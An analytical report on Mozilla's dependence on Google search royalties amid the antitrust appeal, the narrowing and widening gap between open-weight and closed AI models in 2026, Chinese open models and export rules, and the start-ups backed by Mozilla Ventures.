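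Mehta's decision in September 2025 largely suited Mozilla. He barred Google for six years from making exclusive distribution deals for search or its Gemini AI app, but let it keep paying Apple, Mozilla and others. According to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026), he reasoned that ending the payments would hurt browser makers, who might either keep Google as the default and give it the traffic for free, or take money from a search engine he considered worse.

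Google and the government both appealed. Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned. It told the appeals court that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" its search engine because users liked it and it brought in the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government wants to keep the ruling but have the decision on payments reversed, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July.

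In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argues that Mehta never determined whether competition could recover without a ban and that he put other considerations first. The states argue more bluntly that, unless the court acts, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

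They have support from people who share much of Mozilla's distrust of large technology companies. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google’s Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) points out that Mehta condemned payments for default placement in his first ruling but allowed them to continue in his second. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists also asked for a stronger remedy, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*. If the payments helped Google keep its monopoly, it seems odd to allow them.

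Mozilla's best reply is that independent browsers are too small to matter to the search market. They account for 2.3% of the US search traffic that Google's contracts cover, and 1.15% of all US queries. Mozilla also cites the government's own expert, who estimated that a ban on paying independent browsers would move only 0.6% of Google's market share to another search engine. So the ban would do very little for competition in search and could badly damage competition among browsers.

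This is a strong case for exempting small browsers but a weaker one for letting Google keep paying Apple, which controls far more traffic. In 2025 Mozilla focused on independent browsers, but in August 2026 it defended Mehta's refusal to impose a ban more generally, writing that the judge's measures had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct", according to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026). TechCentral.ie notes that Mozilla formally supports neither party. An appeals court that wanted a tougher remedy could still stop the payments to Apple and allow those to Mozilla, which would protect Firefox's income just as well.

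In its August brief, Mozilla also warned the court that without Google's payments it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", as MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026) reported. Mozilla had used the same words 15 months earlier, in its May 2025 brief.

As of 21 October 2026, the court had not set a date for oral argument. The government and Google had jointly asked for argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, and Mozilla has to plan without knowing whether its largest source of income is legal.

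### How long the savings would last

The warning is easier to understand given how quickly Mozilla's $1.4 billion would run out without royalties. If all royalties stopped and Mozilla kept spending as it did in 2024, it would be short by about $501 million a year, since its other income, excluding interest and dividends, was about $87 million. If its cash and investments kept earning about 7% of their value, as they did in 2024, they would run out after three years. At the planned spending for 2026, they would last a little over two and a half.

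That is close to the worst case. If Google's payments were banned, Microsoft could still pay for Bing to be the default, and Mozilla would presumably cut its costs. If royalties fell by half and spending stayed the same, the savings would last about seven years.

It is hard to judge how far royalties would fall. Mozilla's own research suggests they would drop sharply if Bing replaced Google. Mozilla also says its search deal with Yahoo, which ran from 2014 to 2017, taught it that Firefox users prefer Google. Yet royalties rose by a fifth between 2015 and 2016, during that deal, so a search company that badly wants traffic can evidently pay well for it. But Microsoft would have less reason to make a generous offer if Google were no longer allowed to bid.

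Mozilla could give up the browser before it ran out of money. No sensible board would spend the last of its savings on a product that loses hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so the warning about leaving the market is believable even though Mozilla is rich. But that warning is about Firefox, and the alliance could survive financially without it. If Mozilla closed the browser and kept its savings, it could keep spending $130 million a year on AI for about ten years, even if its investments earned nothing, though the cost of shutting Firefox down would shorten that time. Mozilla would also lose its main way of reaching the public.

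The reserves therefore serve two conflicting purposes. Mozilla presents them as capital for long-term bets on AI, but they are also its insurance against losing Google. Money it puts into a start-up that may take ten years to pay off won't be available if the appeals court rules against it in 2027. A cautious board would probably hold on to most of the money until then.

### The double bottom line

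Mozilla's double bottom line of mission and money is partly an attempt to rely less on search revenue. If Mozilla meets its target of 20% growth a year, its non-search revenue will rise from about $90 million in 2025 to about $156 million in 2028.

Meeting that target would be an achievement, but Mozilla would still depend on search. If royalties stayed at their 2024 level, they would still bring in more than three times as much as everything else Mozilla sells or raises. Non-search revenue growing at 20% a year would not catch up until about 2034. The target is best read as a first step, and Mozilla had been growing much more slowly than that. Its 2024 revenue apart from royalties and investment income was about $87 million, so the $90 million it expected for 2025 implies growth of only 3 or 4%, if the two figures count the same things.

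Mozilla sensibly excludes investment returns from the $90 million target, so it cannot meet the target through stock market gains. It also defines the target as "non-search / non-google revenue", which should prevent it from counting a new payment from Google for AI features as diversification. A separate goal is to increase the royalties and dividends that the companies pay their parent by 10% a year, from $24 million in 2025 to about $32 million in 2028. That would cover only a quarter of an AI budget the size of the one for 2026.

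The mission targets are harder to check. Mozilla decides what counts as a flagship AI offering and whether it advances the Mozilla Manifesto, its published statement of principles. Mozilla also aims to document openly how each product and programme is meant to advance those principles, but in June 2025 it had not done so for any of them. The target closest to measuring the alliance is for the community of developers, fellows and supporters to grow by 10% a year, but nobody can tell whether it has grown without a starting figure, and Mozilla had not yet measured its size.

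Mozilla does not say in the strategy paper which should win when mission and money conflict. The Google deal is the obvious example. Financially, Mozilla should keep the deal for as long as it can. There are reasonable mission arguments for and against it, because the payments keep an independent browser alive but also strengthen a company that a court has found to be a monopolist. Mozilla has kept the deal and gone to court to defend it. That may well be right, but it shows how heavily Mozilla weighs money when most of its budget is at stake.

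### Next to OpenAI and Anthropic

When Mozilla announced the alliance, investors had already put more than 40 times its reserves into OpenAI and more than 20 times into Anthropic. Those figures soon went out of date. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, for about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale brought in about 58 times Mozilla's reserves, enough to fund Mozilla's AI budget for more than 600 years.

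The gap in ability to raise money is wider still. In January, Slashdot reported Anthropic's valuation as $350 billion. After its first day of trading, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price, Anthropic could raise as much as Mozilla's entire reserves by issuing new shares worth less than 0.1% of the company, though the share price has moved a good deal since.

This comparison is partly unfair to Mozilla. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic include all the money they have raised, even what they have already spent, while Mozilla's reserves are what it has left. OpenAI and Anthropic spend most of their money on computing power to train and run very large models, which Mozilla has no plans to do. Mozilla also has no debt, and its parent organization has no outside shareholders, so it can wait longer for results.

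The difference in funding still matters wherever Mozilla needs the same things as the laboratories, especially experienced AI engineers, whom it has had trouble finding. A laboratory that can raise tens of billions of dollars can drop a failed product and try again, but Mozilla's $130 million a year is spread over consumer features, developer tools, start-ups and grants, which leaves little for a second attempt at any of them.

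Mozilla's venture fund was already looking for more capital in January 2026, according to Storyboard18. Money from outside investors would let the fund back more companies without drawing further on the reserves that protect Firefox, but those investors may want their money back sooner than Mozilla does.

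## How close open models are to closed ones

Mozilla's plan works only if other organisations keep releasing open models that can replace rented ones. *The State of Open Source AI*, which Mozilla published on 14 July 2026 and revised on 15 September, argues that open models already can. This holds up fairly well for everyday work, but for the hardest work it was nearly right in the summer and much less so by November.

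### How Mozilla made its report

Mozilla combined other organisations' test results and price lists with a developer survey it ran with the research firm SlashData. It also used traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) lists the Linux Foundation and public filings as further sources. In most of Mozilla's report, "open" means open-weight.

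Mozilla has a stake in how close open models are to closed ones, since it builds tools for open models and invests in open source AI. Krikorian told TIME that the report was partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. To its credit, Mozilla named the tasks where closed models still lead, reasoning that a case "that hides its weak points is an advertisement".

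Mozilla was less careful with its headline figure in July, writing that the performance gap with the best closed systems had "narrowed to just 3%". According to IT之家's *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, the figure comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Open models were about 8% behind in January 2024 and level in February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. By March 2026 they were 3.3% behind, so the gap had narrowed since January 2024 but widened since February 2025.

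### The gap in points and in months

For the September edition, Mozilla led with a different measure, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines about ten tests, including coding, science and office work, into one score. On 1 September the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. It was two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much as that model.

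On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, the best open model was five points behind the best closed one on 1 September. The average gap is eight points, or about four months of progress. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months and about seven points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which most people who used both would have noticed.

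Mozilla also calculated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model's "50% horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculated that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, which makes closed models' horizons 1.74 times as long as those of open models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about seven hours.

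Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks of under eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. Those cutoffs are too sharp, because a model fails half the time at its 50% horizon, and success falls off gradually as tasks get longer. Anthropic had also released stronger models than Opus 4.6 by then. Mozilla found that open models were doubling their horizon faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year, but Mozilla's calculation, which it describes as simplified, can't support that forecast.

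Other estimates of the lag were longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei has an interest in the question too, and his estimate covers one kind of skill, whereas Epoch's index averages many.

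### Where closed models kept a clear lead

Much of Mozilla's case for parity in September depended on one model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July. It came first in a ranking of website coding based on developers' blind votes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can do jobs on a computer by typing commands, it scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Carey (2026) noted in *Mozilla Report* that in the July edition, the best open model had scored 67.9 on the same test, about 15 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4.

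Mozilla acknowledges that the companies selling the models ran most of these tests themselves. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so these results are probably close to the best case for its model. Kimi K3 still did well in independent tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third overall in July and first on AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in its index.

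Closed models were clearly better at professional knowledge work, such as the reports and analyses that experts produce. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 on this work by 92 points on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. With that lead, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

The difference was larger for very long documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts hidden in a text of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Closed services also include security certificates and privacy guarantees as standard, which a company running its own model has to arrange on its own.

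The best open models are also too big for most organisations to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even if each were stored in half a byte. Mozilla found that the best open model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. These larger gaps apply to anyone who follows the slogan "owners, not renters" by buying their own hardware.

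### After September

Mozilla's three-point gap became outdated almost at once. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis added harder tests to the index and gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions, to stop companies from tuning their models to them. In version 5, released on 27 October, 60% of the score comes from tests that are private or have undisclosed answers.

Moonshot had introduced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, four days earlier. It scored 55 on the old version of the index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) wrote that no open-weight model had scored so high relative to the frontier before. On the new version, Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 46.

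| Date in 2026 | Version of the index | Leading closed model | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 4 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| 23 October | 4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46–47 | 18–19 |

The gap quadrupled in four days without any change to the models. Moonshot, like many developers, may have optimised for well-known public tests, or the old tests may have become too easy to separate the best models. Artificial Analysis changed both the difficulty and the secrecy of its tests, so the scores can't show which explanation matters more. Either way, the three-point gap in Mozilla's report depended partly on which tests were in the index that summer.

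The rest of the increase was real progress by closed models. Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, but that was the gap in October, before Fable 5.2.

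The lag in months had changed less. EconoTimes, using another Artificial Analysis index that tracks progress over time, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a level first reached by a closed American model. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December, took 177 days to match Fable 5. Mozilla's figure of about four months falls between these two lags. Closed models improved so quickly in the autumn that a lag of a few months left open models much further behind in ability.

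The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo, one of the newer open models, passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on two coding tests. Mistral had also released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

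### Are open models really cheaper?

Mozilla's strongest argument in the report is about price. A model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and $0.40 in December 2025, a fiftyfold fall that Mozilla attributes largely to open models. Carey reports that the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its AI by 73% after moving to open models, and handled 50 million requests a day with a third of the chips it had needed before.

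Krikorian told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models could do many routine jobs for as little as a fiftieth of the price. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, introduces a benchmark for the most valuable expert work, on which GPT-6.2 Astra came first. It similarly argues that many other tasks do not justify the price of Fable 5.2.

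The saving is much less certain among the best models. Mozilla compares list prices per token, but some models use far more tokens than others to do the same job, so Artificial Analysis also measures the average cost of completing a task. In July this was $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. Kimi K3 was much cheaper than Fable 5 but only about 10% cheaper than Sol, which was also a better model than Kimi K3.

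By October, closed models were sometimes cheaper as well as better. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 46 points at $0.82 a task on its lowest effort setting, and Kimi K3 44 points at $2.00 on its highest. Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly reversed this. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points at $2.11 a task on the same version of the index, and GPT-6 Astra 53 points at $3.26 on its highest setting. Then the tests changed, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. By mid-November, the cheapest model at every level of performance came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

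These comparisons leave out some of the savings from openness. Anyone can host an open model, so competing hosts can undercut its maker, and a company with spare hardware can pay even less. But in August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times. Mozilla found no earlier increase in the list price of an open model.

### A third of usage and 4% of revenue

Mozilla wrote in July that open models "power roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but earn only 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, drew on the same report in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* but gave open models 20% of usage and the same 4% of revenue.

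The 4% share of revenue seems to come from the same data as the 20% share of tokens. With those shares, closed models earn six times as much per token as open ones. This agrees with a Linux Foundation analysis that Mozilla cites, which found that closed models cost about six times as much per call at similar performance. If open models handled a third of tokens and still earned 4% of revenue, closed models would earn twelve times as much per token. Mozilla probably combined two data sets, since the "third" describes traffic on OpenRouter.

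Under either figure, low prices explain most of the difference, because competing hosts of an open model cannot charge the markups that closed suppliers do. When a company runs an open model on its own machines, that usage produces no revenue. Mozilla cites an estimate by Nagle and Yue that customers could save $24.8 billion a year by choosing open models where they perform as well as closed ones.

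Customers benefit from this, but it is a problem for the companies that pay for training. They can still make money by selling access to their own models. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached about $300 million in June, up from about $200 million in April, according to a Bloomberg report cited in NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. But once Moonshot publishes the weights, other hosts can take some of those customers.

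OpenRouter's figures are also less representative than *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) claims. It studied more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic from the service, which has over five million developers and more than 300 models, and called this a "representative cross-section" of how people use models. The figures exclude what people type into the ChatGPT and Claude apps and what large companies send directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, so they undercount the use of closed models. They also undercount open models, because they exclude those that run on private machines. Developers who use a routing service are likely to care about price and to switch models readily, so they probably favour open models more than most customers do.

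Open models overtook closed ones in this market in 2026. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter's ten largest labs, shows closed models leading 60 to 40 in March and open models leading by the same margin by mid-June. In August, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. Eight of the ten most used models that month, measured by tokens, had open weights.

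### From trying a model to relying on it

Developers who try open models often don't build finished products with them. In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, including half who used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, meaning in software that people use, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

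The difference is smaller across all the developers in the sample. Multiplying the percentages gives about 40% with an open model in production and 45% with a closed one. Open models are therefore not far behind in production use, even though a larger share of the developers who use them never put one into production.

Company size makes a bigger difference for closed models than for open ones. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rises from 54% in businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% in those with more than 1,000. For open models it rises only from 53% to 57%. Mozilla has quoted 53% as the production rate for open models, but that appears to be the small-business figure; the overall rate is 51%. The "950+ developers" in Mozilla's launch post are probably the 954 professionals in this part of the survey.

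SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better with open models too. It concludes that what is missing is the software and services around the model, where Mozilla has also chosen to work. The conclusion is plausible, but it suits Mozilla, and there are other possible reasons that better tools would not change. Large companies may prefer closed models because they want a supplier to hold responsible when something breaks, or because they already buy from Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

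The developers' own answers give partial support to Mozilla's explanation. The most common difficulties with open models were these:

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |

Only 17% complained that the models were not good enough, which is good evidence that quality was not the main obstacle in May. Cost was the most common complaint, although Mozilla had written that the problem was "tooling, not budget". Mozilla responds that cost does not distinguish people who gave up on open models from those who kept using them. Those who gave up were more likely to mention operational problems, such as integration and maintenance. Carey adds that projects with an outside vendor reached production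 far more often than those that companies built alone. This suggests a need for paid support as well as better free tools.

The answers also varied by region. In North America, 21% of developers reported no major challenges, compared with 5% in South Asia, where security and compliance were the biggest worry. Open models were most popular in Greater China and East Asia, where 89% of developers used them. In Western Europe, where governments often talk about independence from American technology, 70% did, and more developers used closed models than open ones.

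### Who makes the open models

Mozilla wants AI to depend less on a few companies, but the most used open models come largely from China. Chinese companies built seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten in August. Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter usage grew from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than half, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen also overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million.

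China's government has encouraged its companies to release open models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, contrasts American laboratories, which spend heavily on computing power for frontier models, with a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid use across the economy. American limits on chip exports are part of the reason for China's strategy. Free models help Chinese companies gain users abroad, but the government could change its mind if it decided that the companies were giving away too much.

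In 2025, Mozilla feared that open developers might stop releasing their strongest models. If Chinese companies did so, the damage would probably be gradual. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, expects products built on existing Chinese models would keep working but slowly fall behind, because startups and researchers depend on each new release as a stronger base. Sequoia also cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models.

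In the United States, the threat in July was that the government would stop Americans from using open models. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* describes reports that the administration was considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order, mainly against Chinese releases. That month Mozilla signed NVIDIA's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged the United States to lead in building open-weight AI. In September, Krikorian wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". But the administration could reconsider a ban, especially if somebody used a Chinese model in a serious attack.

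On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft exempts technology already public through open source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but publishing the weights of a new model might require permission, which would be awkward for Mozilla. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the proposal had not stopped major releases.

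American chip policy may slow Chinese model releases sooner. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart, up from six months, and that another Chinese company, Z.AI, might delay its next model until 2027.

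Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were the two models that brought open models within three points of the closed leaders in 2026, so a long delay at Moonshot alone could undo much of the progress that Mozilla reported. Mistral and Amazon offer some protection against this, as does Meta if it keeps releasing weights, but none of them had matched Moonshot's best models.

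## Mozilla Ventures and the start-ups it backs

Mozilla has invested in Oumi, Flower and more than 50 other start-ups through its fund, Mozilla Ventures. It cannot make Moonshot or Mistral keep releasing models, but it can invest in companies that help other people train and adapt them. Its shareholdings are small, and only a minority of the companies make open source AI. The fund has brought Mozilla close to many of the founders it wants as allies but has given it little power over what they do.

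### How the fund works

Mozilla (2022) announced Mozilla Ventures in November 2022 with an initial $35 million. Mohamed Nanabhay, who had worked at Al Jazeera and sat on the Mozilla Foundation's board, runs the fund. It usually invests at the pre-seed or seed stage, when a company may have little more than a small team and a prototype, but it occasionally backs older companies. By January 2026 it had backed more than 55 companies, including ten added in 2025, according to Mozilla's *What we’re building*.

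Mozilla does not usually publish what it pays for a stake. If it had spread the full $35 million evenly over 55 companies, each would have received about $640,000. The actual average is probably lower, because venture funds normally hold back some money for fees and later rounds in their best companies.

Around the launch, Mozilla said the fund first considers whether the founders have a compelling product and share the values in the Mozilla Manifesto, then assesses the team and the business as any investor would. A product has to advance only "one or more" of those values, which include privacy, inclusion, transparency and human dignity. Of the first three companies it backed, one protected patient data, one helped people avoid harassment on social media, and one managed passwords for businesses.

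The test does not require openness either. In June 2025 Mozilla counted "10+ open source AI companies" in a portfolio of about 50, among them Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. So perhaps a fifth of the companies worked on open source AI, which Mozilla most wants to see succeed. Some of the others have good reasons to be less open. Mozilla's *How founders are meeting the moment* describes how Lelapa AI, which builds models for African languages, licenses its data on terms meant to give their speakers a share of the value.

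Mozilla also signs side letters with founders. These are private agreements that supplement the main investment contract and give one investor particular rights or assurances. Mozilla calls its version a "lightweight tool for aligning with founders" but has not published the terms. They could require a company to keep its code open or merely record that both sides care about privacy, and "lightweight" suggests something closer to the second.

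Mozilla first tried its double bottom line in the fund. It made the Manifesto a formal part of each investment decision throughout what it calls "Fund I", then adapted the approach for its own organisations.

### The search for outside money

The name "Fund I" implies a second fund. At the launch, Mozilla planned to grow the fund through partnerships and was already talking to possible limited partners, the outside investors who supply most of the capital in a typical venture fund. Three years later, it was still "exploring raising additional funds", according to Capoot (2026) in *Mozilla building an AI ‘rebel alliance’ to take on OpenAI, Anthropic*.

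Mozilla does not appear to have announced a second fund or any outside investors since then. In mid-November 2026, the Mozilla Ventures home page, *Investing in founders that push the internet*, mentioned neither. Funds often raise money privately for months before they announce it, so this does not mean Mozilla has failed to raise any. But for now, the alliance's investment arm seems to invest Mozilla's own money.

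It is too early to judge the returns, because Mozilla allows each fund 10 to 12 years to pay back the reserves, which for this one means roughly 2033 to 2035. If Mozilla owned 2% of each company when it was sold, the companies would have to sell for a combined $1.75 billion to return the original $35 million. Most venture funds rely on one or two big successes to recover their investment, and a holding like Hugging Face could matter more than dozens of the others.

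Ten to twelve years is normal for a venture fund, so Mozilla is not unusually patient. Some builders of public-interest technology want investors to wait longer than usual. On a February 2026 call that Nanabhay joined, one participant, Susan Bratton, said that five to seven years was too short to build a safe and auditable platform and asked for "longer money", according to Mozilla Ventures' *(Human) agents of impact are shaping the algorithm for ‘good AI’*. Mozilla could offer that more easily than most investors, at least until it takes outside money.

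### Three ways to help people train models

Oumi makes an open source platform for training, testing and running AI models. It also supports fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. Oumi wants AI to be open source in the strict sense, with code and training data published along with the weights. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company is a public benefit corporation and that Venrock and Obvious Ventures led its $10 million seed round. Mozilla invested in Oumi in 2025.

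In March 2026 Oumi launched a second platform, which automates building custom models for companies that lack the time or experts to do it themselves. By then its open source project had nearly 9,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and dozens of research institutions had adopted it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oumi aims to simplify and automate custom AI model development* (2026). The figures are Oumi's own, and stars measure interest better than use because anyone can give one with a click. The new platform will be a better test of demand, because it depends on businesses choosing a small custom model over a large rented one.

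Adaption, based in San Francisco, seeks much the same customers. Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy founded it after leaving the Canadian AI company Cohere. Mozilla Ventures calls their approach a "bet against brute-force AI", meaning a bet that progress doesn't require ever larger training runs. In February 2026, Adaption raised $50 million in a seed round led by Emergence Capital, more than Mozilla set aside for its entire fund. In May, it introduced AutoScientist, a product that automates fine-tuning so that a model can learn a specific skill quickly. Openness is much less central to Adaption's pitch than to Oumi's.

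Mozilla therefore owns part of two companies that launched automated tools for customising models within about six weeks of each other. An ordinary fund would be happy with this, since it needs only one of them to succeed. Backing both also fits Mozilla's wish for many AI stacks with interchangeable parts. But the alliance's members may have to take customers from each other before they take any from OpenAI.

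Transformer Lab, founded in 2024 in Kitchener, Ontario, works at an earlier stage of the process. Its open source tools connect a researcher's experiment to whatever computing power is available, then automatically run standard or custom tests on the resulting model. In *Mozilla’s open source AI alliance is taking on Big Tech* (Hemmadi, 2026), co-founder Ali Asaria says the company wants people everywhere to be able to do research as good as the big laboratories'.

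Transformer Lab had fewer than ten employees in November 2025 and, as of January 2026, had not disclosed how much Mozilla or anyone else had invested. By April its customers included university research groups and "neolabs", new commercial laboratories that hope to rival the big ones. The company eventually wants to develop its own models too. Its tools could easily help a neolab build a closed model rather than an open one. Mozilla would probably accept that, because another laboratory, even a closed one, would make the industry less concentrated.

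### Training without collecting the data

Flower's software bears most directly on computing power, the layer of the AI stack where Mozilla has least to offer. The company makes a widely used open source system for federated training. In the standard version, a central server averages the participants' changes into a new model and sends it out for another round. Each participant's contribution is weighted by how much data it has, so a hospital with 9,000 records would count nine times as much as one with 1,000.

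The records never leave the hospitals, but the changes to the weights can reveal something about the records unless the system adds further protection. Speed is a bigger problem. Training a large model requires exchanging a lot of data, and chips inside one data centre can do this far faster than machines in different cities. In 2025 Flower and another start-up, Vana, trained a model with 7 billion weights on machines scattered around the world, but Kimi K3 has 400 times as many weights.

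Felicis, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $20 million round for Flower in 2024. Mozilla's contribution is not public. Of the start-ups it backs, Mozilla has most clearly planned to use Flower's technology itself. In June 2025, Mozilla wanted to begin several experiments that year with Flower and others to test whether people would let independent developers use data from their apps if people could control how it was used.

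### Governance software for regulated companies

Trail, a German company founded in 2023, sells AI governance software to companies in regulated industries. Such software helps a company keep track of the AI systems it uses, assess their risks and produce the documents that regulators ask for. Mozilla took part in Trail's pre-seed round in 2024.

A bank needs this kind of record whether its model comes from OpenAI or runs on its own servers, so Trail can do well even if open models lose to closed ones. Trail is closer to Mozilla's older idea of trustworthy AI, in which companies answer for what their systems do, than to its newer campaign for open source. In January 2026 Trail and Mozilla were discussing working together more closely, possibly on an open source framework, but at that point it was only an idea.

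Governance is one of the fund's larger themes. Nanabhay's *Backing bold ideas* lists Credo AI, Fiddler and Holistic AI as other investments in the field, along with Armilla AI, which offers insurance for AI. Many of their customers will be companies that rent closed models, and these start-ups make renting safer. The work is useful and Mozilla is right to value it, but it does not reduce anyone's dependence on the big laboratories and might even make companies more comfortable with that dependence.

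### What the founders think of the alliance

Mozilla's annual report lists 13 "rebels", starting with Anna Spitznagel, co-founder of Trail. In a CNBC interview published the day the report came out, she called the rebel alliance a "fun analogy" but said that "rebel" had the wrong association. She supports the movement for trustworthy AI but also wants to join a revolution "that actually enables us to deploy AI and not hinder it". Her reservation is understandable, since she sells to regulated companies, whose compliance departments are unlikely to want a supplier known as a rebel.

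Transformer Lab's founders were lukewarm about the "rebel alliance" label. Tony Salomone admitted he sometimes talks that way "to get people kind of excited". Asaria had never used the term but described a group of small AI companies that keep in touch, meet at conferences and "don't want to see just a few big companies win". That is close to what Mozilla means by the alliance, so Asaria seems to accept the idea without using the name.

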